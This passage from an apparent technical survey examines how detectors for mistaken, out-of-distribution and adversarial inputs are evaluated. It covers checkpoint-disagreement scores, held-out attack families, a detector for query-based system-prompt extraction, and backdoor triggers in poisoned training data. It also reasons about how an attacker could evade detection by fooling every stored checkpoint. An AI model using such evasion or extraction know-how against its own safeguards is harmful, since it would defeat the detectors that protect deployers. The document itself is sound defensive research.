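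Pick a training example at random and record 1 if checkpoint t disagrees with the finished network about it, and 0 if they agree. Let e_t be the average of this result over the training set and v_t its variance. (In the score, v_t is a weight that rises during training, whereas this variance falls.) Chebyshev's inequality limits how often any random quantity lies far from its average:

P(|result − e_t| ≥ c) ≤ v_t / c².

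Now take a new input whose own result at checkpoint t is a_t. Any training example with the same result lies exactly |a_t − e_t| from the average, so we can use that distance as c:

share of training examples with the same result at checkpoint t ≤ v_t / |a_t − e_t|².

The share of training examples with the same whole sequence of predictions as the new input can't exceed the smallest of these bounds, because each of those examples must match the input at every checkpoint.

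Suppose 2% of training examples disagree with their final label at some late checkpoint. The variance is then 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. If the new input also disagrees there, the bound is 0.0196/0.98², or about 2%. If it agrees, the bound is 0.0196/0.02² = 49, which sets no limit because a share can't exceed 1. The inequality is barely needed for a single checkpoint, since we already know that exactly 2% of training examples disagree there. But it does give a reason to weight late disagreements more heavily, because they are rarer among training examples.

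Rabanser and colleagues found that e_t soon fell close to zero and that, after an early phase, the variance v_t shrank steadily. The smallest bound therefore comes from an input's last disagreement, and their first idea was to score each input by 1/v_t at that point. But the exact time of the last disagreement can change when the same network is retrained, so they summed 1/v_t over all the disagreements instead, which ranked inputs consistently better. They also replaced the measured variance with a simple formula, 1 − t^k. If t is measured as a fraction of the whole training run, dividing by this formula gives later disagreements more weight, as the weight (t/T)^k does, though the two weights are not identical.

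Their lemma describes the result as a limit on the probability that x is a training example, but the proof limits the share of training examples that behave as x does. Neither is the probability that x is acceptable, because that also depends on how other inputs behave. In the invented example, suppose 40% of misclassified digits disagree at the late checkpoint where only 2% of training examples do. A disagreement there is 20 times as common among mistakes as among training examples, so it is good evidence of a mistake. But if only 1% of printed letters disagree at that checkpoint, a disagreement is weak evidence that the input is not a letter. This is the same problem as with the two bell curves, where one number counted for or against OOD depending on the alternative.

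Rabanser and colleagues say that their bound may be loose, and the 2022 version states that the method has no formal guarantee of correctness. Conformal calibration could give SPTD a guaranteed false-alarm rate, but again it would not guarantee how many bad inputs SPTD catches.

### Why late disagreement might mean uncertainty

Rabanser's thesis adds an explanation based on sampling. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. Because each batch is random, training moves among several of these settings instead of settling on one immediately. If we treat the late checkpoints as a sample of these settings, their disagreement about an input shows that the training data do not determine its label.

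Two kinds of uncertainty can make a network's prediction for an input change during training. The label may be ambiguous, as with a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, so different batches push the prediction in opposite directions. Or there may be too few similar training examples to determine the answer. SPTD combines both kinds into a single score that doesn't distinguish them.

Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the ambiguous case with two clusters of 1,000 points in a plane and a linear classifier that has to separate them. When the clusters lie on top of each other, the labels are effectively random, yet softmax confidence is high over much of the plane. The boundary between the classes moves around from one training step to the next, so SPTD gives high scores over a wide area and rejects the points there.

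When the clusters are far apart, the boundary stays still and SPTD scores are low everywhere. Low scores are right for points that resemble the training data, but a point far beyond both clusters would also get one, because it would stay on the same side of the boundary late in training. In this example, SPTD measures how firmly the training data determine which known label a point gets. Li, Lu and colleagues made the same criticism of softmax confidence.

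The Detectron test described earlier is related, but it trains new classifiers to disagree with the deployed one. SPTD can only use disagreements that arise by chance during one training run. If the checkpoints all rely on the same features, there may be no disagreement, even when the training data don't determine the input's label.

A deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points, samples a wider range of possible weights than the checkpoints of one run. Rabanser compares the set of possible weights to a landscape with several valleys, where low ground means a good fit. The checkpoints of one run mostly come from the bottom of one valley, while separate runs can end up in different valleys. If one run always classified the letter B as 8 and another always classified it as 3, B would get a low SPTD score in each run, but comparing their predictions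 in an ensemble would reveal the disagreement.

Rabanser and colleagues also combined the two methods by calculating an SPTD score within each of the ensemble's networks and averaging the scores. If each network's checkpoints are compared only with that network's final label, as the formula suggests, this average would still miss the letter B. Both runs would have low scores, and the average does not reflect that their final labels differ.

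Rabanser lists three practical limits:

- Very large networks, or training schedules that shrink the steps too aggressively, can produce late checkpoints that are almost identical and so have little to disagree about. Saving more checkpoints or adding a few separately trained networks may help.
- If the training data change during training, early checkpoints have learned a different task, and their disagreement may reflect that change.
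- The scores put inputs in order of risk but are not probabilities, so a user who wants to guarantee a certain coverage has to calibrate them.

The first of these limits matters even in ordinary training. The CIFAR networks trained for 200 passes through the data, and the step size halved after every 25. In the last 25 passes it was 1/128 of its starting value, so the network was changing least when SPTD gives disagreements the most weight. An image whose label still changes at that stage is probably close to a boundary, so late changes are useful for finding ambiguous images. They would not reveal a foreign image that lies far from every boundary.

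### Results on ordinary mistakes

The table shows the percentage of accepted answers that were correct at several levels of coverage for ResNet-18, a common network design. The ensemble contained ten networks.

| Dataset | Coverage | Softmax confidence | Deep ensemble | SPTD | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
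| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 98.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 98.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 75.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 78.2 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70% | 86.4 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 92.9 | 94.8 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 98.1 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 |

SPTD did better than softmax confidence at every level below full coverage and about as well as the ensemble. At 90% coverage on CIFAR-10, its advantage over softmax confidence was only 0.1 points. The advantage grew as the network answered fewer inputs, because softmax confidence can't remove the network's most confident mistakes. At 50% coverage, about 14 of every 1,000 accepted images were misclassified with softmax confidence, compared with about 2 with SPTD. On two other datasets, of food and car-model photographs,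 SPTD also matched or beat softmax confidence at every level.

Rabanser and colleagues stopped training the better classifiers once they reached the accuracy of the worst, so all the methods have the same accuracy at full coverage. The comparison therefore measures how well each method ranks answers, separately from how accurate its classifier is. Equalizing accuracy also removes an advantage that ensembles normally have, since averaging several networks tends to make the labels more accurate. An engineer deciding whether to use an ensemble would want to count that advantage.

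SPTD takes much less computation to train than the ensemble because it needs one training run instead of ten. However, it requires storing the checkpoints and running each new input through all of them. Ten checkpoints were enough to reject no more than 30% to 50% of inputs, and 25 to 50 gave good results over the whole range of coverage. With ten checkpoints, classifying an input takes about as much computation as it does with the ensemble.

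Following earlier research, Rabanser and colleagues set their thresholds on the test images. To check whether this inflated their results, they set thresholds on half of the test images and measured accuracy on the other half, and they found no statistically significant difference. This check relies on both halves coming from the same source. The researchers warn that coverage can differ from what the user intended if new inputs come from another source, so the hospital in the earlier example could not assume that a threshold set on images from its old scanner would reject the same share of images from a new one.

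### House numbers and one attack

Besides ordinary mistakes, Rabanser and colleagues tested SPTD on one set of OOD images, photographs of house numbers from the standard SVHN collection, and on one attack, projected gradient descent (PGD) aimed at the finished network. They ran both tests on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. In all four cases, the OOD or attacked images scored noticeably higher than ordinary test images. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

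House numbers differ from CIFAR photographs in both class and appearance, so the test can't show which difference raised the scores. None of the network's labels fits a house number, so all its predictions on these images are wrong. A detector could therefore pass this test by identifying unreliable predictions, without being able to tell that an image came from a different source.

The experiment compared images of house numbers with the whole CIFAR test set, including the images the network had misclassified, which make up about a quarter of the set for CIFAR-100. SPTD is designed to flag misclassified images, but flagging one counts as a false alarm here. The experiment may therefore understate how well SPTD separates images of house numbers from correctly classified photographs.

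The attack result probably has a different cause from the result on ordinary mistakes. This is an inference from the formula, and Rabanser and colleagues did not test it. SPTD compares the earlier checkpoints' labels with the final label, and an attack on the finished network changes that final label. Suppose all five checkpoints in the earlier example label a photograph "cat", so its score is 0. An attacker then alters the photograph until the finished network labels it "dog". If the alteration changes only the finished network's label, the other four checkpoints still label the photograph "cat", and the score jumps to its maximum of 1.20. This can happen even when the photograph is clear and every checkpoint labels it with high confidence.

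The score falls as the same change fools more of the earlier checkpoints. If the change also fools checkpoint 4, the score is 0.56. If it fools checkpoints 3 and 4, the score is 0.20, which is below the threshold of 0.5. Late checkpoints are the most likely to be fooled because they most resemble the finished network, and they also carry the most weight. In the CIFAR experiments, however, fooling a few late checkpoints would not have lowered the score enough to avoid detection. A change that fooled every checkpoint from the last 25 passes through the data, and none before, would still score about 358 out of a possible 533.

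An attack on the finished network alone is thus close to the best case for SPTD. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for one change that makes every stored checkpoint predict "dog", which would bring the score back to zero. That search is harder than fooling a single network, but the PGD experiment doesn't measure how much harder. If the designer keeps only ten checkpoints to save computing time, the attacker has only ten related networks to fool.

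### OOD detection can peak before training ends

The SPTD experiment with house numbers gives one result for a whole training run. Other researchers have measured OOD detection at different points in training, using scores computed from one checkpoint at a time.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data and tracked how well the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number, detected three OOD collections. Detection peaked around pass 60 and then got worse, although the networks' error on ordinary test images was still falling. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with other network designs, training schedules and datasets.

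They attribute the problem to the last part of training, when the network memorises unusual examples. The images that the network still got wrong at pass 60 tended to have odd features or confusing backgrounds. Fitting them made the network more confident in general, including about OOD images, and the scores of in-distribution and OOD images overlapped more. They also continued training a network with typical and with atypical images, and found that the atypical ones could harm OOD detection.

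They then tried to undo this in trained networks. Their method switches off a small random share of the weights, which makes the network fail on the unusual examples first, and records the higher training error. It then adjusts the full network until its training error reaches that level. A variant keeps the original weights and learns which ones to switch off when scoring inputs for OOD detection. The table gives the share of OOD images detected at a 5% false-alarm rate, with classification accuracy in brackets.

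| Training data | Finished network | After forgetting | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% (94.0%) | 67% (92.8%) | 69% (94.0%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 22% (74.9%) | 26% (64.6%) | 28% (74.9%) |

On CIFAR-100, forgetting the unusual examples lowered accuracy by ten points, and neither version improved the AUROC. The network needs these examples to classify well, even if learning them makes it worse at detecting out-of-distribution images.

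*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for text. The researchers fine-tuned three pretrained language models to classify film reviews, news topics or questions. They saved checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 steps and repeated each run with three random seeds. The models had converged by 3,000 steps and showed no sign of overfitting even at 20,000, since the error on held-out text did not rise. Yet longer training made OOD detection worse for every combination of model and score except RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance. Performance at a fixed threshold declined more than the AUROC. Colombo and colleagues recommend stopping training early if OOD detection matters.

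These findings suggest that SPTD could detect OOD inputs poorly, because its weights favour the same late period. With k = 2, about 78% of the total weight falls in the last 40% of training, which in the image experiments came after OOD detection had peaked. In the text experiments, with evenly spaced checkpoints, more than 99% would fall after the models had converged. If growing confidence on foreign inputs means that their predicted labels stop changing, SPTD will give those inputs lower scores, because late disagreements count most.

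Neither group counted label changes. A network can label a foreign image a truck with high confidence at one checkpoint and a ship with equal confidence at the next. Softmax confidence would miss such an image both times, but SPTD would catch it. The result on house numbers suggests that at least some foreign images behave this way. A foreign image may also have one label at pass 60 and a different one by the end of training, and that change would add to its score.

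The best value of k may therefore depend on what the method is meant to detect. Rabanser and colleagues found that values from 1 to 3 worked best for ordinary mistakes. A smaller k, or a score that leaves out the last part of training, might work better for OOD inputs. But a designer would need some OOD inputs to find out, and part of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require any.

### Inputs that stay wrong throughout training

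The letter B in the first table is the kind of input SPTD can't catch, and some evidence suggests that real inputs behave like it. *Understanding Out-of-distribution* (Adila and Kang, 2022) tracked language models' predictions for in-distribution and OOD text over the course of training. Among the examples a model consistently got wrong, those from OOD text had the opposite grammatical features to those from in-distribution text. The paper also found preliminary signs that models rely more on shallow cues with OOD text, such as how many words two sentences share.

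Suppose a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and it is given "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". The two sentences contain the same words, so a model that relies on shared words will say that the second follows from the first. If it learned this cue early in training and kept using it, every checkpoint will give the same wrong answer and the SPTD score will be zero. The training data do determine the model's answer here, through a cue that happens to work on ordinary text.

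A model with three or more labels can be wrong at every checkpoint while alternating between two wrong answers, and SPTD would detect that. To learn how often SPTD would miss errors, researchers would need to count the wrong answers that stay the same from the middle of training to the end, separately for each kind of shift. Rabanser and colleagues cite Adila and Kang as having used similar signals for OOD detection, but Adila and Kang present their study as an attempt to understand how OOD text differs from ordinary text. Their study doesn't show that instability is a reliable sign of OOD inputs, and the consistently wrong examples are evidence against that.

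### How the training recipe changes detection

A score based on the course of training should depend on how the network was trained. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured how strongly training choices affect ordinary OOD detectors. They compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways, some with blended or distorted images, some with adversarial examples, and some with longer and more elaborate schedules. They ran 21 detectors on each network, using eight OOD datasets that ranged from closely related classes to artificial images.

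Average AUROC for OOD detection rose with network accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, then declined slightly as more advanced training pushed accuracy higher. The kind of OOD collection accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, more than either did on its own. Several leading detectors did best, or nearly so, on the original network, which suggests that their designers had tuned them to it. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that researchers should test detectors on networks trained in many different ways.

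None of the 21 detectors used earlier checkpoints, so the study is only indirect evidence about SPTD. But Rabanser and colleagues tested SPTD mainly on networks trained with one basic recipe, and SPTD may be more sensitive to the recipe than detectors that use only the finished network, because it also uses checkpoints saved during training. For instance, some modern recipes keep a running average of the weights and use that as the finished network. If engineers save the averaged networks as checkpoints, neighbouring ones will be very similar and seldom disagree, which is the loss of diversity that Rabanser warns about. If they save the unaveraged ones, every checkpoint will differ from the averaged network whose labels SPTD is supposed to check. The same threshold would mean something different in each case.

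Krumpl and colleagues also measured how closely a detector's ability to find misclassified images is related to its ability to find OOD images. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for three of their detectors. The second-to-last column is for separating OOD images from ordinary images that the network classified correctly, and the last column is for separating them from ordinary images that it misclassified.

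| Detector | Finding mistakes | OOD against correctly classified images | OOD against misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Distance to nearby training examples | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

GRAM, which uses statistics of the features in many layers, was no better than chance at finding mistakes. But it was almost as good as softmax confidence at telling OOD images from correctly classified ones, and far better at telling them from misclassified ones. So a detector can be good at either finding mistakes or detecting OOD inputs without being good at both, and SPTD's success on ordinary mistakes is weak evidence of how well it will detect OOD inputs.

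If SPTD resembles softmax confidence in this respect, its OOD results will also depend on how many mistakes the network makes. Based on the figures in the table, softmax confidence would have an overall AUROC of 85% for a network that is right 76% of the time, and 89% for one that is right 93% of the time. The detector would score higher only because there would be fewer misclassified ordinary images to confuse with OOD images, not because it recognised OOD images better. SPTD results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the networks were right 93% and 75% of the time, would be comparable only if researchers reported results for correctly and incorrectly classified images separately.

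## Tests on attack families the detector has not seen

Rabanser and colleagues tried SPTD on a single attack, PGD, but a real attacker can choose any method. Researchers therefore often build a detector with examples of some attacks and test it on others, which they call unseen. Such a test proves more when the unseen attacks differ more from the ones used to build the detector.

### How researchers group attacks

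The table describes six common attacks on image classifiers.

| Attack | How it finds an altered image | What it changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step in the direction that raises the classifier's error | Every pixel, by the same small amount | The classifier's weights |
| PGD | Many such steps | Every pixel, up to a fixed limit | The classifier's weights |
| Carlini–Wagner (CW) | Optimisation that balances a small change against a confident wrong answer | Any pixels, with a small total change | The classifier's weights |
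| Square | Random trials, keeping the ones that help | Square blocks of pixels, up to a fixed limit | The classifier's outputs on many trial images |
| Flow | Optimisation of a smooth distortion | The positions of pixels | The classifier's weights |
| Patch | Optimisation of one small area | That area only, by any amount | The classifier's weights |

Researchers usually class FGSM and PGD as gradient-based attacks, CW as optimisation-based, Square as query-based, Flow as spatial, and patches as a separate family. Attacks on language models form another family, called prompt-based, in which the attacker chooses the wording of a request.

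PGD and CW both compute gradients, and papers differ on whether they belong to the same attack family. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) count them as separate families in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) put both into one group of gradient and optimisation attacks in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. If a detector trained on PGD catches CW, it has passed a test on an unseen family under the first grouping but not under the second.

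A detector receives only the altered image, not a record of how the attacker found it, so the third column of the table may matter most. PGD and Square search in very different ways, but both can change pixel values up to the same limit. Flow follows gradients, as PGD does, but it warps the image instead of changing pixel values directly.

### Three test designs

Ben Hmida and Khan (2026), in *NeuroTrace*, ran three kinds of test that are easy to confuse. Their detector records which parts of a classifier respond strongly to an input, along with the weights that connect them. This gives a graph for each input, and a second network labels the graph as clean or attacked. They used a CIFAR-10 classifier and six attacks. FGSM, PGD and APGD, an improved form of PGD, are white-box attacks, and Square, SPSA and SIT are black-box attacks. The tests were:

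- Train on one attack and test on new images altered by the same attack.
- Train on a mixture of all six attacks and test on each one separately.
- Train on the white-box attacks and test on the black-box ones, then do the reverse.

Only the third design tests unseen attacks. Ben Hmida and Khan point this out themselves and avoid calling the detector from the second test "attack-agnostic". The table shows each detector's accuracy, in percent, at distinguishing clean images from attacked ones.

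| Test attack | Trained on this attack | Trained on all six | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| PGD | 97.8 | 99.8 | 96.7 |
| APGD | 97.5 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Square | 98.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 |
| SPSA | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| SIT | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |

The middle column shows near-perfect results on six attacks that the detector had already seen. The results in the last column are also high, and Ben Hmida and Khan regard them as their strongest evidence that the method carries over to other attacks. But the percentages in that column are consistent with testing on only about 30 clean and 30 attacked images per attack. If so, a single image changes the accuracy by 1.7 points, which could explain why FGSM seems easier to detect when the detector has never trained on it. The detector raised no false alarms in half of these tests, but with 30 clean images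 its actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%.

The held-out attacks also had much in common with the training attacks. SPSA estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs, and SIT computes them on a substitute network. All six attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its full range, which is easily visible and nearly ten times the common limit of 8/255. The experiment therefore shows that the detector works when the attacker has a different kind of access, but it provides much less evidence about fainter changes or other kinds, such as patches and distortions.

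The size of the alteration also seems to affect how easily a detector catches an attack. In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on images altered to make a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, comply with harmful requests. Its accuracy was 94.8% when each pixel could change by up to 64/255, but 86.8% when the limit was 16/255. Researchers who hold out an attack but allow large pixel changes may therefore be giving the detector an easy test.

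### Training on PGD and testing further away

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a wider range of changes. They used models like CLIP to score each image against 70 general descriptions in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. Their detector summarises the 70 scores in 43 numbers, including measures of how much the scores change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then uses these numbers to classify the image as attacked or not.

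This detector was trained on PGD alone and tested on four other attacks. These included MI-FGSM, a repeated version of FGSM that carries momentum from one step to the next, and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes improved forms of PGD. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over three image datasets and three networks.

| Test attack | Detector trained on that attack | Detector trained on PGD only | Softmax confidence |
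|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 98.4 | 96.8 | 93.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8 | 95.0 | 87.3 |
| CW | 98.1 | 94.5 | 78.1 |
| Flow | 99.6 | 92.8 | 85.3 |

The loss from not training on an attack ranges from 1.6 points for AutoAttack to 6.8 for Flow, and grows as the attacks become less like PGD. Flow was the easiest of the four to detect when the detector had trained on it and the hardest when it hadn't. On one dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran AutoAttack in a fallback mode that takes 20 steps. Their highest held-out AUROC, 99.8%, came from that dataset and attack, so it may be weak evidence of how well the detector handles unfamiliar attacks.

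The new detector's advantage over softmax confidence also depends on the dataset. Softmax confidence needs no examples of attacks, yet it beat the PGD-trained detector in 8 of the 12 comparisons on Tiny-ImageNet. The new detector has better averages in the table because softmax confidence did badly on the STL-10 dataset and on CW images from CIFAR-10.

A detector with an AUROC in the low nineties can still miss many adversarial images. In a separate experiment, a simplified version of the detector had an AUROC of 94.7% but missed 26% of PGD images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give no false-alarm rates for the held-out attacks, but with an AUROC of 92.8% on Flow, the detector probably misses a similar share or more.

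Kaul and colleagues trained their detector on two attacks, FGSM and PGD, and tested it on four others. The detector rounds each pixel to a neighbouring prime number, and a secret key determines whether it rounds up or down. It then compares the image's nearest neighbours among the rounded images with its nearest neighbours in a classifier's feature space. An attack usually moves an image in the feature space, and the detector checks for a mismatch between the image's position there and its position among the rounded images.

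The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first column comes from the main experiments, in which the detector was presumably trained on the same attacks used to test it. The other columns are for detectors trained on FGSM and PGD. Feature squeezing, one of the older methods, checks whether the classifier's output changes when the image is simplified.

| Test attack | Prime detector, main experiments | Prime detector, attack unseen | Feature squeezing | Mahalanobis distance |
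|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 97.0 | 97.5 | 90 | 71 |
| Spatial | 96.8 | 95.5 | 92.5 | 86 |
| Patch | 98.0 | 95 | 89.5 | 91 |
| Square | 97.6 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 88 |

The prime detector lost nothing on CW, which Kaul and colleagues place in the same group as PGD. It lost most on Square, where feature squeezing did slightly better. These results don't fit the idea that detectors carry over best to attacks that change an image in the same way, because Square, like PGD, changes pixels up to a fixed limit. Grouping attacks by search method doesn't explain every result either. The response-profile detector lost more on CW than on MI-FGSM or AutoAttack, although all three use gradients. The right grouping may depend on what a detector measures.

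Two further baselines, MetaAdvDet and MagNet, did much worse. MetaAdvDet is designed to adapt to new attacks, but its accuracy here was about 49%, no better than guessing. It was also near 50% in the main experiments, so it may not have worked in this set-up, and beating it is weak evidence for the prime detector. Judging by its reported figures, the prime detector flagged between 5% and 11% of clean images in the held-out tests. That would be too many for a system in which attacks are rare.

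### A good ranking with a bad threshold

FeatureLens computes 51 properties of an image, mostly describing its fine detail and the directions of its edges, and passes them to a simple classifier. It uses no information from the classifier under attack. Yang and colleagues trained it on one attack at a time and tested it on the others. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet.

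The hardest case was training on CW and testing on DAmageNet. The table shows the results, in percent, for three simple classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy, trained on DAmageNet | Accuracy, trained on CW | AUROC, trained on CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 98.2 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| Small neural network | 99.6 | 86.2 | 99.2 |
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 99.5 | 89.8 | 99.3 |

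The neural network misjudged about 14% of the images, even though its AUROC was 99.2%. It still ranked nearly every attacked image above nearly every clean one, but the threshold it had learned from CW images was wrong for DAmageNet. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a table of AUROCs would not have shown this problem. Setting the threshold on clean images alone, as conformal methods do, would probably have avoided most of the errors.

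The averages that Yang and colleagues report for unseen attacks, such as 95.5% for XGBoost trained on CW, include results on a mixed test set of all four attacks, one of which the detector had trained on. They also write that they kept DAmageNet for testing only, but their results include detectors trained on it. Neither point changes the main finding that most transfers worked well and a few lost ten points or more.

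### Two held-out attacks that are nearly the same

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tested SAEgis, a detector that uses a sparse autoencoder, on a vision-language model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's internal signals as a combination of a few features from a long list, here up to 64 out of 32,768. SAEgis picks 256 features that respond more strongly to attacked images than to clean ones, then flags any image that activates too many of them.

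The researchers chose the features using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested the detector on two newer, stronger ones, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The table gives detection rates in percent, M-Attack first and FOA-Attack second. The first two datasets contain natural images and the third contains medical images.

| Where SAEgis reads the model's signals | NIPS17 | LLaVA | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
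| First layer of the vision part | 91, 90 | 98, 98 | 83, 83 |
| Link between the vision and language parts | 35, 37 | 58, 56 | 30, 28 |
| Three layers combined | 99, 98 | 99, 98 | 90, 91 |

The choice of layer mattered a lot. At the link between the two parts, SAEgis caught 95% of M-Attack images on NIPS17 when the researchers had chosen its features using M-Attack, but only 35% when they had used SSA-CWA. They suggest that different attacks leave similar low-level traces, such as altered textures, which early layers pick up, but change the image's overall meaning in different ways deeper in the model.

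The results for the two held-out attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, never differ by more than two points. The features that respond to them are also almost identical, which the researchers attribute to the attacks' similar design. Counting the two attacks as one unseen attack would be fairer than counting them separately.

FOA-Attack wasn't completely unseen either. The researchers had used it in preliminary experiments to decide which layers to read and how many features to keep. An attack can influence a detector through such choices even if none of its images appear in the final training set, so a strict held-out test has to exclude the attack from those decisions too.

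### False alarms on harmless images from elsewhere

A detector may catch unseen attacks only because it flags anything unusual. To rule this out, researchers need to test it on inputs that have shifted for harmless reasons. Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave real-world shifts to future work, and NeuroTrace's tests use ordinary images as the clean inputs.

SAEgis does include such a test. It selected features and set the threshold on one dataset, aiming for a 2% false-alarm rate, then tested the detector on another dataset with the same attack. The table shows the false-alarm rates implied by the paper's precision and detection figures for the three-layer version.

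| Set up on → tested on | Features chosen with SSA-CWA | Features chosen with M-Attack | Features chosen with FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 → medical | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| LLaVA → medical | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Medical → LLaVA | 2% | 10% | 16% |
| Medical → NIPS17 | 3% | 19% | 22% |

With 100 clean images per test, differences of a few points could be chance, but 22% is far above the 2% target. The clean images in each row come from the same dataset, so differences across a row are due to the attack used to choose the features. The same method can therefore flag few new harmless images or many, depending on the attack used to set it up.

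Detection rates alone can mislead. A simpler baseline compares the model's internal signals for an image with the averages for clean and attacked images. When it was moved from medical images to LLaVA, it caught every M-Attack image but also flagged every clean one. Another baseline, PIP, which uses the model's attention patterns when it answers irrelevant questions, had a false-alarm rate of about 2% but caught only 34% of the attacks. SAEgis caught 99% and falsely flagged 10% of clean images.

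None of these tests changed the attack and the source of the images at the same time. A hospital that installed a detector would face both changes, and the separate results don't show their combined effect.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a detector should flag a harmless change. Kaul and colleagues list Gaussian blur among the attacks that their detector should catch. Their discussion of harmless corruptions also lists several kinds of blur, but it reports results only for Gaussian noise. A camera that is slightly out of focus and an attacker who blurs an image can produce nearly identical pictures, so a detector that gets better at flagging blur as an attack will also raise more false alarms on blurry photographs.

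### Leaving out one family of prompts

Prompt-based attacks allow a cleaner test in one respect, because researchers have many kinds of harmless text available. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies attempts to make a language model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the developer. Its detector, AdvGuard, first scores each request separately. It then links requests in a session that have similar meanings, because a request for "guidelines" that may be innocent on its own probably isn't when it is one of thirty variations. A small network classifies the resulting pattern.

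Nayan and colleagues used four main attack families, which generate requests using repeated paraphrasing, mathematical optimisation, an AI agent trained to extract prompts, and random mutation, respectively. When they left each family out of training in turn and tested on it, AdvGuard detected 99.98% of the attacks on average and raised no false alarms.

In the main tests, where the detector had trained on the attack families, it detected between 91% and 100% of attacks, with false alarms on up to 3.4% of harmless requests. Leaving a family out of training is unlikely to make its attacks easier to detect, so the held-out test was probably easier in some other way, such as its mix of requests. The test is also strictly held-out only if the first stage, a language model trained on a broad range of known leakage attempts, had not trained on the missing family.

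Nayan and colleagues measured false alarms on harmless text from several sources. With the paraphrasing attack, AdvGuard flagged 3.4% of school mathematics problems, about 1% of reading-comprehension questions and none of the film reviews. They also tested ordinary conversations of several turns, which are a demanding test because people naturally return to the same topic, and this resembles the pattern the detector looks for. False alarms there ranged from 1.3% to 3.4%. However, all the text was in English, and every attack aimed to recover hidden instructions.

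### Attackers outside the laboratory

The held-out tests described here used previously published attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that seemingly reliable detectors have often failed under detector-aware evaluation, in which the attacker takes the detector into account. A good result on an unseen family doesn't replace that evaluation, because an attack can be new to the detector without being designed to evade it.

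A detector that looks for faint pixel changes may also miss changes that real attackers make. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, describes the phishing pages mentioned earlier, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images. Such a detector may also miss a photograph of someone wearing a mask to fool face recognition.

Kaul and colleagues tested their detector on 13 attacks in their main experiments, and it did worst on Gaussian blur, one of the closest to what these attackers did. It caught 73% of the blurred images, compared with at least 94% for each of the other attacks. Four older detectors caught between 12% and 50%. The comparison is rough, because blurring a whole CIFAR-10 image differs from blurring a logo on a fake bank page. But it suggests that high scores on gradient-based attacks are weak evidence of how well a detector will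 handle the simple methods that people have actually used.

Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages on which the detector was uncertain, so their sample would miss any page that had fooled the detector completely. Records like these show that simple attacks occur, but not how common the more successful ones are. Researchers could still use such records to build realistic held-out families, for instance by collecting cropped and masked pages and keeping all of them out of training.

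### Training dynamics of poisoned examples

SPTD uses no examples of attacks, so every attack is unseen and there is no family to hold out. Results are missing for attacks other than PGD. The closest evidence on how different attacks affect training dynamics comes from research on poisoned training data.

In a typical backdoor attack, an attacker adds images with a small trigger, such as a coloured square, to the training set and labels them all "truck". The network learns to classify any image with the square as a truck. Defenders try to find these images by tracking each training example's loss, a measure of how badly the network's output fits the example's label.

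Anti-Backdoor Learning, which Li, Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2021, relies on networks learning poisoned examples unusually fast. A trigger such as a coloured square is a simpler cue than the shape of a truck, so the loss on poisoned images drops early. The method sets aside the examples with the lowest loss early in training and later makes the network unlearn them. It can fail if the trigger is hard to learn, because the loss on poisoned images then falls no faster than the loss on clean ones.

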